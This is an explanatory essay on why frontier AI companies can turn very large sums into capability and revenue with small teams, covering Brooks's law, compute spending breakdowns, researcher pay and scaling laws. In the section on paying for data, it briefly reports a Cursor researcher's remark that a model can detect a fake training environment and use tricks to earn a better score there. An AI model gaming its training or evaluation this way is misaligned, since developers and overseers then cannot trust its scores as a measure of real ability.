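# Capital intensity in frontier AI: how small teams turn very large sums into capability and revenue

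## Why software startups could not use very large sums, and what is said to have changed

Capital intensity is the amount of money a business must commit to produce something. It is high for railways and steel mills. It was traditionally low for software companies, which needed programmers and a modest number of computers, and could copy a finished program for almost nothing. Companies that develop artificial intelligence differ because they need enormous amounts of compute (computing power for AI, usually rented by the chip-hour), both for training, which is making a model, and for inference, which is running it. Some of them raise hundreds of millions of dollars before they have sold anything.

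Martin Casado and Sarah Wang, who invest in such companies at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argue that too much money used to harm a software startup because the company could only spend it on people, who take time to coordinate. Now, they argue, a small team can spend a fortune on compute, get a better model, win users and revenue, and go back to investors for more. Casado gave a hypothetical example on his firm's podcast in August 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *知名风投a16z* (2026). Twenty years ago, he said, a ten-person startup could not have spent $1 billion. Ten years ago it would have hired engineers and slowed down, but now, he said, twenty people can put the money to good use.

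Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive on the same podcast, pointed out that this had happened before. For the first thirty or forty years of computing, money limited what people could do, because they had to get hold of a computer before they could use one. So the change is large compared with the past few decades of the software industry, but less so compared with the whole history of computing.

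### Two meanings of capital intensity

A company with a billion dollars and twenty people has a capital intensity of $50 million per worker. Investors and accountants also care about capital intensity per dollar of revenue, and a company can be high on one measure and low on the other.

If the twenty people bring in $2 billion of revenue with their $1 billion, they have committed 50 cents per dollar of revenue. An ordinary software company with 2,000 employees might commit $400 million, mostly to salaries and marketing, and bring in $200 million. That is only $200,000 per worker, but $2 per dollar of revenue. The AI company is therefore 250 times as capital-intensive per worker and a quarter as capital-intensive per dollar of revenue. If its revenue were $100 million instead, it would have committed $10 per dollar of revenue, while the amount per worker would be the same. A large budget per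 worker describes how a company operates, but is not evidence either way about whether it is profitable.

Renting chips can obscure how much capital a young AI company needs, because the company may own little beyond laptops and desks. Renting 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, around the clock for a year, would cost about $175 million. The chips would be on another company's balance sheet, but the AI company would still have to find the cash, without any customer revenue if it were still training its first model.

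Companies that rent chips must often also sign a compute commitment, a contract to pay for future capacity that often binds them whether or not they use it. In a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, Casado and Wang described how these contracts have become part of fundraising. An early funding round used to mean a cheque for $20 million to $60 million. A large round now usually mixes financial investors with strategic investors, meaning suppliers or customers such as cloud and chip companies, and the strategic part comes with a compute contract that can take months to negotiate. Wang said the two sides must settle, among other things, whether the supplier takes shares in exchange for the computing power.

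### Why more people did not mean faster software

The classic account of why money could not speed up software development is Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966 and had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. He objected to the person-month as a unit of work. Cost depends on the number of people times the number of months, but progress does not, because people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task without having to talk to one another. Workers can do this when picking cotton, but not in systems programming.

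Brooks divided the extra work of adding people into training and coordination. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so training grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Coordination grows faster. If every part of the work needs separate coordination with every other part, a team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. Twenty people make 190 pairs and 40 make 780, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the pairs. Companies use managers and departments to avoid having everyone talk to everyone, so the formula is closer to an upper limit than a prediction. Some work, especially debugging, also has to happen in sequence, no matter how many people are available.

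Brooks worked through a small example. Three programmers have four months to do twelve person-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the three veterans spends the next month training them. At the end of that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and five people have one month to do it. Dividing the job five ways instead of three has also wasted some finished work and lengthened the testing. Brooks reckoned that the product would be as late as if the manager had added nobody. He summed this up, "oversimplifying outrageously", as Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

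Large systems needed many programmers, even though they slowed each other down, because a small team would take too long. Brooks imagined ten superb programmers building OS/360, each seven times as productive as the average, with another sevenfold gain because a small team wastes less effort on communication. They would still need about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete.

This dilemma helps explain Casado's claim about AI. Twenty researchers who rent ten times as many chips still have only 190 pairs of people among them. The chips have to exchange data too, and coordinating a large cluster takes engineering work, but adding chips does not add people who need the project explained to them. If the extra computing does the job that extra programmers used to do, which Brooks's arithmetic cannot establish, a team can stay small and still take on a large project.

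### How starting up became cheap, and too much money became a worry

In the 1990s, a new internet company had to buy servers, networking equipment, databases and storage before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. This changed in 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compares startups in the sectors that gained most from cloud computing, such as online retail and social networks, with startups in other sectors, before and after the change. In the sectors that gained most, first funding rounds shrank by 20% on average, and venture capitalists nearly doubled the number of first investments they made each year. They also took fewer board seats and dropped more of the companies after a single round, a style known as "spray and pray".

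There is a finding in the same study that popular accounts of cheap startups tend to miss. Companies in the favoured sectors that survived for three years or more raised as much in total as before. Renting a server in fact costs more per unit than buying one. What fell was the price of finding out whether an idea worked, and the big spending moved to a later date, when the company knew more. Dropbox, the file-storage company, started in 2007 and kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015, then moved to its own once it was large enough for that to save money. (Two of the three authors advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, a venture firm that supplied some of the data.)

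Renting computers made one generation of startups cheap to begin, but the next generation, AI companies, also rents them and still needs very large sums. A web company in 2008 rented more servers as it gained customers, while a company that trains a large model pays most of the rent before it has anything to show a customer.

During the cheap years, many investors came to see a very large early round as dangerous. Marc Andreessen gave the reasons in a 2007 blog post, *Part 6 How much funding is too little?*, which Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he co-founded two years later, republished in *The Pmarca Blog Archives*. He wrote that a startup with too much money hires too many people, and hires salespeople before the product is ready. Managers come to see hiring as their whole job. Schedules slip because nobody is afraid of running out of cash. The engineering team grows until the "Mythical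 Man Month" effect sets in, and the best people leave. He named five companies that raised too much, spent it and failed, including General Magic and Trilogy Systems. Scott Kupor, also of Andreessen Horowitz, told Fortune in 2019 that a large round also raises what investors expect by the next one, and that a company that falls short can end up worse off than if it had raised less.

This was never a consensus. Andreessen's own advice in that post was to raise as much as possible without losing control of the company, and then to live as if most of it were not there. He valued the money as insurance, and wrote that his company Opsware, originally called Loudcloud, would have gone bankrupt without it. His partner Ben Horowitz later argued publicly for spending heavily, citing the $350 million that Loudcloud raised in its first 15 months. The investor Fred Wilson answered in *Being Fat Is Not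 Healthy* that most founders could not raise money like that, and should stay lean until they had ample evidence that customers wanted the product. Hoffman, in *Why You Need To Raise More Money Than You Think You Need*, went further than Andreessen and recommended giving up efficiency for speed in many cases. These are practitioners' judgements, many drawn from companies they ran or funded, but they do support a modest version of the old rule, that a startup without a proven product had few good ways to turn a very large sum into a better product quickly.

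### From Sutton's lesson to Casado's

Casado takes his explanation of what changed from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use ever more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". In chess, he wrote, researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed about twenty years later, with search combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did far more computing beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton saw the same pattern in computer vision.

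The lesson is bitter because building human knowledge into a system always helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off and a cruder approach that uses more computation overtakes it. Sutton identified search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving without limit as computation grows.

Six years later, Casado (2025) drew the economic conclusion in *Bitter Economics*, an essay of 19 November 2025, writing that the industry now builds "systems that turn large amounts of capital into working solutions". Before AI, nearly every ambitious computing project grew into a complex engineering problem, and Brooks had explained why money could not speed up such projects. The scarce resource was people who could be brought together and coordinated, so overfunding was "most often deleterious to a startup". Casado argued that AI projects use far more capital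 with far smaller teams and turn it into record growth in users and revenue. For a wide class of technical problems, the main questions now are whether there are enough data and chips to solve the problem and whether the solution is useful enough to earn back its cost.

Sutton expects computation to win because it keeps getting cheaper, through Moore's law and its successors. In his account, researchers need only wait for the same budget to buy vastly more, and no organisation has to outspend another. Casado, by contrast, describes companies that buy a great deal of computation at today's price. For that to work, a bigger budget must produce a better model now, which is the regularity that researchers call scaling laws. Sutton's history makes this regularity plausible but does not establish it. Falling prices also complicate Casado's case, since a latecomer can buy the same computation next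 year for less than a pioneer paid.

Casado qualified his claim. He wrote that AI is often a "tremendously inefficient way to solve a problem" and that it suits tasks that are hard to specify but possible to check, such as code and mathematics. He expected most traditional software to survive. He also said that the fastest-growing AI companies are hiring software engineers as fast as they can, which is slightly at odds with the picture of the tiny team. He thought capital would work this way only until the industry met "the next wall of complexity". The essay is a hypothesis from someone who sees many companies from the inside, and it contains no company accounts or measurements.

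Casado also has a financial stake in AI companies. In the Latent Space interview, he listed large AI model companies that Wang had worked with, and she recalled the firm's January 2023 investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. Dotan (2026), in *A16z's Martin Casado*, reports that Casado leads the a16z infrastructure team, which was involved with both Cursor, a coding tool, and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and Stripe has agreed to buy OpenRouter. According to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*, the two deals together are worth more than $8 billion to the firm. A venture firm with very large funds has an interest in the idea that startups can make good use of very large sums. But Casado has also profited from Cursor, which built its business largely on other companies' models and is the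 kind of company that would be in danger if his argument is right.

### The argument in five premises

Wang described the cycle step by step in the Latent Space interview. A company raises money, puts it into compute and gets some kind of breakthrough. It builds the breakthrough into its own product, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, and gains users, perhaps by charging them less than the service costs to run. It raises again while momentum is at its peak, and repeats. Casado called this a capital flywheel unlike any seen before, and said that a team of twenty people, or even ten, could raise money and release a better model within a year. Taken together with the essay, the argument has five premises:

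1. A few people can spend very large sums on compute and data.
2. This spending reliably buys capability.
3. Capability quickly brings users and revenue.
4. Growth lets the company raise more.
5. Whoever can raise most can outspend rivals.

If a few people can spend a very large sum, an investor can write a bigger cheque without wrecking the team, but the team may still waste the money. Casado's larger idea, that AI turns technical problems into economic ones, also requires that spending reliably buys capability. Wang made this condition explicit when she said that investors can, for the first time, trace dollars to outcomes, "provided that scaling laws are holding". If they stop holding, a small team with a billion dollars is making an ordinary research bet with far more money than usual.

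The flywheel works only if capability also brings in revenue and investors keep funding growth, but it does not require a profit. A company could repeat the cycle several times while losing money on every model, as long as the next funding round closed. Casado suspects that many of these companies are "borrowing against the future". The first four premises could therefore all be true of a business that never repays its investors.

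Conclusions about competition depend on the fifth premise, the only one that compares one company with another. If half a dozen companies can each raise tens of billions of dollars, the first four premises may hold for all of them, but none has a moat, a lasting advantage that protects its profits from imitators. The most dramatic claim in the interview is that a leading model developer might outspend all the companies that build on its models combined. That would require every premise to hold and the developer to stay well ahead in raising money, round after round.

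## What the money buys, and how small the teams are

A few people can spend very large sums because most of the money goes to computing power, or compute. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the best available, buys compute for experiments, for the final training run behind each released model, and for inference. It also buys data and pays its staff. Most of the research compute goes into experiments that the public never sees.

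### Where the money goes

The earliest case with reasonable figures is OpenAI in 2024. Press reports collected by the research group Epoch AI gave $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion as part of a research bill that OpenAI was spreading over several years. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the company's total R&D compute spending that year at about $5 billion. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs that produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for testing ideas at small scale, generating synthetic data (training material that models write), basic research, and training models that OpenAI never released.

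OpenAI might have been unusual, but in January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose their compute bills. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs had cost with this formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates are based on a chip with a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 15% to 35% of that peak for most of the work and priced at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final training runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Three companies are a small sample, but final runs were a minority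 of research compute spending at all of them, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

This matters for the small-team argument because a handful of people can watch over a final run, which is one big job, but someone has to think of each experiment, set it up and interpret the results.

OpenAI's spending then grew faster than expected. Epoch AI cited a projection of about $9 billion for research compute in 2025. The company's audited accounts, which the journalist Zitron (2026) obtained for *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show that Microsoft alone charged it $10.59 billion under research and development. Research and development as a whole made up 56% of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs that year. Another 22% was cost of revenue, most of it for running the models, 17% went to sales and marketing, and 5%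 to administration. Those categories mix chips with salaries. A breakdown by Epoch AI comes closer to separating them, for three other companies:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
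| Other | counted under staff | 27% | 15% |
| Compute per dollar of staff cost | at least $2.30 | $3.75 | $2.70 |

The Chinese figures come from listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. By these figures, all three companies spent well over twice as much on compute as on people, which is the clearest evidence that a company with a modest payroll can direct a much larger budget.

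By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's application to list its shares, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the same quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That margin implies costs of about $15 billion, of which compute was roughly two-thirds. The remaining $5 billion covered staff, data, marketing and other costs. That is $20 billion at an annual rate, about seven times what Anthropic spent on the same things in 2025, while compute spending grew about sixfold. Compute therefore does not appear to be displacing other spending, though the two sources may count costs differently (adjusted margins usually exclude pay in shares, for instance).

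### Paying for data

None of these breakdowns lists data as a separate cost. Developers license text, images and recordings from publishers and other owners. They pay experts, such as doctors and programmers, to write hard problems, supply good answers and grade the model's attempts. They also buy or build environments for reinforcement learning, which are practice settings where the model attempts a task and software scores the result. One example is a copy of an office computer with files and programs on it.

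Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, built a business selling training data to AI developers that reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue in roughly a year, according to the notes to a 2026 podcast episode on Moon.fm. "Gross" presumably means before Handshake pays the experts. A year of sales to all its customers at that rate would pay for about nine days of Anthropic's compute. Developers also buy data from Handshake's competitors and make it themselves, but total spending on data would have to be many times Handshake's sales to rival the spending on chips.

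Money for data is also harder to spend well. Cursor, a coding-tool company, trained its model Composer 2 on infrastructure from Fireworks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that a practice environment has to resemble a real user's computer as closely as possible. A model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then use tricks that earn a better score there. Surplus chips at worst sit idle, but buying more badly made environments can make the model worse, so someone who understands the training has to check the environments that arrive.

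### What $1 billion buys a team of twenty

If a team spends $1 billion in one year renting chips at $2.50 an hour, which is inside Denain and Wu's range, it gets 400 million chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 45,700 chips running day and night. The same budget would rent about 76,000 chips at $1.50 an hour, or 38,000 at $3.00.

At $300,000 per engineer, the same $1 billion would pay for about 3,300 engineers for a year. Brooks's formula gives about 5.5 million pairs of people who may need to communicate, compared with 190 for twenty researchers. Even if managers reduced that communication, nobody could recruit 3,300 engineers, explain the project to them and get a year's useful work out of them in the same year.

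Twenty people can start jobs on 45,700 chips. A researcher submits a program and a list of settings, scheduling software spreads the work over the machines, and the cloud company replaces the ones that break. Using the chips well is harder. If the team spends 10% to 23% of its budget on the final run, as the three companies did, that run would occupy all the chips for about five to twelve weeks. If 80% of the money is left for experiments, each person has $40 million to spend, enough to run about 1,800 chips around the clock all year. Few scientists in any field have had to find worthwhile uses for that much equipment. The team may run short of ideas before money, and it could then spend the rest on experiments from which it learns little.

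The example is plausible. Discovery Loop, which the former Google scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, had 43 people when it announced a first funding round of $1.2 billion, or $28 million per person. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that within days of the launch the team had organised its work around its own version-control system, distributed file system and cluster scheduler. It has since run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents try to improve parts of its models and infrastructure, and Dean describes its experiments as similar in scale to those of much larger organisations. He also claims that its people are at least ten times as productive as those he has seen elsewhere, but doesn't specify the metrics. Dean gives no figure for compute and reports no finished model. Still, his account suggests that a few dozen experienced people can build,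 in about three months, the systems needed to spend very large sums on experiments.

### Who counts as the team

Casado spoke to Latent Space in general terms about teams of ten or twenty. In a later interview, which the newsletter The AI Corner summarised, he said about 20 people built "one of the very famous models" at a cost of "probably $2 billion plus". That would be $100 million or more per person. He did not name the model, so nobody can check the figure or whom he counted.

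Team size depends heavily on who is counted. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. The models differed in size and scope, but so did the customs for giving credit. A short list can leave out the people who kept the cluster running, and a long one can include anyone who once improved a shared tool. About 20 people could plausibly have made the main decisions on a $2 billion model. If they worked inside a large company, however, they had colleagues who prepared the data, maintained the software, tested the model and had built its predecessors. Brooks's coordination problem would then still exist between the team and the rest of the company.

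OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people, and OpenAI's spending on sales and marketing rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. But their workforces are still small relative to their revenue. Google had around 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion a year, which is a little under $1 million per employee. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $67 billion at an annual rate, so it would need more than 70,000 employees to have the same ratio. With 10,000 employees it would have $6.7 million in revenue per employee, and with 5,000 more than $13 million. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. That would be $4 million per employee with 10,000 people and $8 million with 5,000.

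Revenue per worker is a misleadingly high measure for any company that buys most of what it sells. After paying for compute, Anthropic has about $27 billion a year left, which is still a high $2.7 million per worker if it has 10,000 workers. The correction is larger for some application companies, whose products run largely on models made by others. Cursor announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion in run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied up to a year) with a little over 300 people, or about $3.3 million each. If 70% of that revenue went to model developers, a figure invented for illustration, Cursor would have kept about $1 million per worker, which would be excellent for a software company but no longer extraordinary.

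A large compute budget does not by itself produce a high ratio of revenue to staff costs. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic took in at least $1.55 for every dollar it spent on staff. MiniMax took in $1.10 and Z.ai 38 cents. All three spent heavily on compute relative to their payrolls, so the high ratios at Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence about their sales, and only weak evidence of whether small teams spend money well.

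### The people on other payrolls

The teams look small largely because most of the work happens elsewhere. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, half of its total costs. Cloud partners own nearly all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cites a reported contract under which Anthropic pays Elon Musk's company xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute. At that rate, the entire budget of the team of twenty would last 24 days. Money spent on compute also pays the wages of many people at the chip designers, factories, builders and power stations that the cloud companies rely on. Experts write and mark the training problems, and thousands of programmers maintain the open-source software that nearly every developer uses.

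But Brooks's law applies only to people who have to understand the same project. A technician can replace a faulty chip in a Microsoft data centre without knowing what OpenAI is training on it, and OpenAI does not need to know who the technician is. Microsoft has coordination problems of its own, but it solves them once and spreads the cost over many customers. The web startups of 2008 relied on Amazon's engineers in the same way. So the objection is a good argument against the view that AI needs little human labour, but it does not refute Casado's narrower claim that a few people can direct a very large budget.

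That claim holds better for some inputs than for others. A chip-hour is close to a standard good, and open-source software comes ready to use, though someone usually has to adapt it. The claim fits training data less well, because the buyer must explain what it wants and then inspect what it gets, as a manager would. It also fits the largest compute deals less well, since a contract for $15 billion a year needs constant attention from both sides. Buying from outside removes the need for some managers but adds creditors. OpenAI had liabilities to Microsoft of $3.64 billion at the end of 2025.

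### The price of researchers

When a company can buy almost everything else by contract, the few people it must employ become very valuable. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the venture firm Sequoia Capital, described pay packages in the tens and hundreds of millions of dollars, and "seemingly even billions" for a few stars. In February 2026, when one of the Latent Space hosts suggested that this was a passing episode caused by Meta, Casado agreed about the largest offers but said that pay had also risen at lower levels. He said many people he interviewed for his own investment team already had offers of around $10 million a year. Wang added that even an "L5", a mid-ranking grade for engineers at large technology companies, could get an offer in the tens of millions. Both recruit in this market and hear about its upper end, so their figures don't show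 what the average offer is.

OpenAI's pay in shares rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in 金融界's Chinese report on the company's results, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). At an annual rate this is more than $10 billion, or about $1 million per employee if there are 10,000 employees and $2 million if there are 5,000. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, so staff are a second large use of capital, though well behind compute. Paying staff in shares uses capital but no cash, since existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller fraction of the company.

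Such pay is easier to justify when each researcher controls a large budget. In the worked example, paying twenty people $10 million a year each would cost the team $200 million and leave $800 million for compute, or $40 million per person. A researcher who gets 25% more out of that $40 million than the next-best candidate has earned back the whole salary. On Casado's unnamed model, at $100 million per person, a 10% improvement would be enough. Employers cannot measure such differences accurately in advance, so some of these salaries must be mistakes. But the reasoning explains why companies with bigger compute budgets bid more for the same people.

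Sequoia Capital argued in 2025 that a shortage of talent had replaced coordination as what limits a company, because compute was becoming abundant and new breakthroughs would have to come from people. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all presented talent as their main advantage at the time. But in 2026 compute is scarce as well as talent. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and Casado told The AI Corner that he expects supply constraints to ease only in about 2028.

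Casado doubts that the shortage of researchers will last. He told the Financial Times that he keeps seeing teams without doctorates or famous universities behind them build great models once they have money, data and chips. He thinks the scarce resource for now is knowledge held by people who happened to be "in the room" at places like OpenAI when the methods were new. As that knowledge spreads, their advantage should shrink. In the meantime, he sees a practical reason to back celebrated researchers, because they can raise the most money and hire the best twenty people. Discovery Loop fits this description. It received thousands of applications within a day of its launch, and its staff did more than 400 interviews in person before they had an office. Casado did not name the unknown teams that impressed him, so it is hard to judge how close they came to the frontier.

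Money also affects the two limits differently. Higher pay does not reduce the number of conversations that a team of a thousand needs, but it does let a company that is short of talent outbid a rival for the right person. The rival is then left with a vacancy, and the supply of people who have trained a frontier model grows only as fast as others get the chance to train one. When every developer raises more at once, part of the new money must therefore go into higher pay for the same people, which buys no additional research. Hiring researchers is also less secure than renting compute. A company that rents chips for a year can count on having them for the year, but researchers' contracts are short, and a competitor can make them an offer at any time.

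## How reliably spending buys capability

According to Wang, the capital flywheel depends on scaling laws continuing to hold. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs to predict how good a larger run will be. The best-known one, from 2022, predicts only how well a model guesses the next fragment of a text, so predictions about exam scores, useful work or revenue need separate evidence.

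### The arithmetic of a scaling law

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, software feeds the model text in fragments called tokens, has it predict each token from the ones before, and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The loss is the average error of those predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula to their final losses:

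L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on finite text. α and β determine how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, the part that spending can reduce.

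Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND. The same budget can pay for a large model trained on little text or a small model trained on a lot. To minimize loss, a developer with more compute should increase N as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54, which is roughly the same rate for both. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as its older model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

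When a developer splits the budget this way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α + β)), where C is compute. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, αβ/(α + β) is about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or about 0.70, a reduction of about 30%.

The original fit had two mistakes: DeepMind's fitting software stopped too early, and the paper rounded an exponent too coarsely. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a figure in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, so ten times the compute cuts the loss above E by about 34%, more than in the original fit. The new fit also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches what DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the published fit implied about 70.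 *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 re-examination, confirmed the basic guidance. A modified formula in *Skaling* (2026) predicts runs far outside the fitted range better than the Chinchilla formula does. Its errors ranged from about one-sixth as large to nearly as large, depending on which smaller runs went into the fit.

At the chip speeds and prices in Denain and Wu's estimates, training Chinchilla would cost roughly $1 million to $3 million today. The team of twenty could afford a final run of $100 million, which would cut the reducible loss by about half according to the re-estimated formula. A $1 billion run would then remove about a third of what was left. These figures suggest that each further tenfold increase in spending removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, but they are long extrapolations, since the largest models in the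 original fit had only about 16 billion parameters.

### Why a lower loss is not the same as useful ability

In the re-estimated formula, Chinchilla has a total loss of 1.97, and ten times the compute would reduce it to 1.92, a drop of less than 3%. A loss of 1.97 corresponds to an average uncertainty among 7.2 equally likely next tokens, compared with 6.8 for the bigger model and 6.2 for a perfect predictor. The loss averages over all tokens, including many that are just the obvious end of a common phrase and a few that determine whether a proof is correct, so a slight drop can accompany a large improvement in mathematics or none at all.

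The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that training on 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest possible loss from a training budget. Developers also consider the cost of running the model, so a company that expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates training compute directly to benchmark scores rather than to loss. It uses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 50% would score 69%, and one that scored 90% would score 95%. Scores therefore rise predictably with compute, but the number of points gained depends on the starting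 score.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Since late 2024 developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning. OpenAI's use of it grew more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for a scaling law for this kind of training, and found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve. In slightly simplified notation:

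Gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which a run achieves half of the possible gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. If s is 1, a run achieves 50% of the possible gain at M, 91% at ten times M, and 99% at a hundred times M, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8% of the possible gain.

The curve predicted results well for one stable recipe. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, the next 50,000 followed it closely. But different recipes had different ceilings. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. According to the fitted curve, more spending alone would never have taken the less precise version past 52%, so someone had to find the problem. Some methods that led at small budgets also fell behind at large ones. A bigger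 model raised the ceiling too, so a company can sometimes raise it by spending more. The largest run would have cost $500,000 even at $5 per chip-hour, so these results come from budgets far below those of frontier developers.

It is also less clear what this money buys outside the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Fitted curves predicted later training more reliably in some domains than in others.

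A finished model can also use more compute on each question, by reasoning for longer or by making several attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. More attempts don't help with a problem the model can never solve, and something still has to pick out the correct answer. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that Cheng and colleagues used, the Qwen model before reinforcement learning succeeded 3.8% of the time with one attempt and 34% with 1,024, so a thousandfold increase in spending multiplied the success rate by nine. Reinforcement learning raised those figures to 9.9% and 51%. In mathematics, however, it usually raised the success rate for one attempt and lowered it for 1,024. Part of the benefit of reinforcement learning is therefore that the model needs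 fewer attempts to find answers it could already find by trying often enough.

### The trend in overall capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between models means anything. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best models without extended reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be part of that calculation. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts it at 166, which is about where the trend line runs in September and October 2026. (Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so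 earlier scores can shift by a few points, as Globaia, a site that charts the index, points out.)

This progress has been steady, but spending explains only part of it. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If spending explained all of the progress, 14 points a year would mean 23 to 29 points for every tenfold increase in spending. The true figure must be lower, because methods improved and chips became cheaper over the same period. The faster trend began with a new method, training models to reason at length before they answer. That method also gave companies something new to spend money on, so the effects of spending and better methods are hard to separate.

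The trend line also includes only models that set a record when they came out. It is good evidence that some company will turn the next round of spending into a better model, but much weaker evidence that any particular company will.

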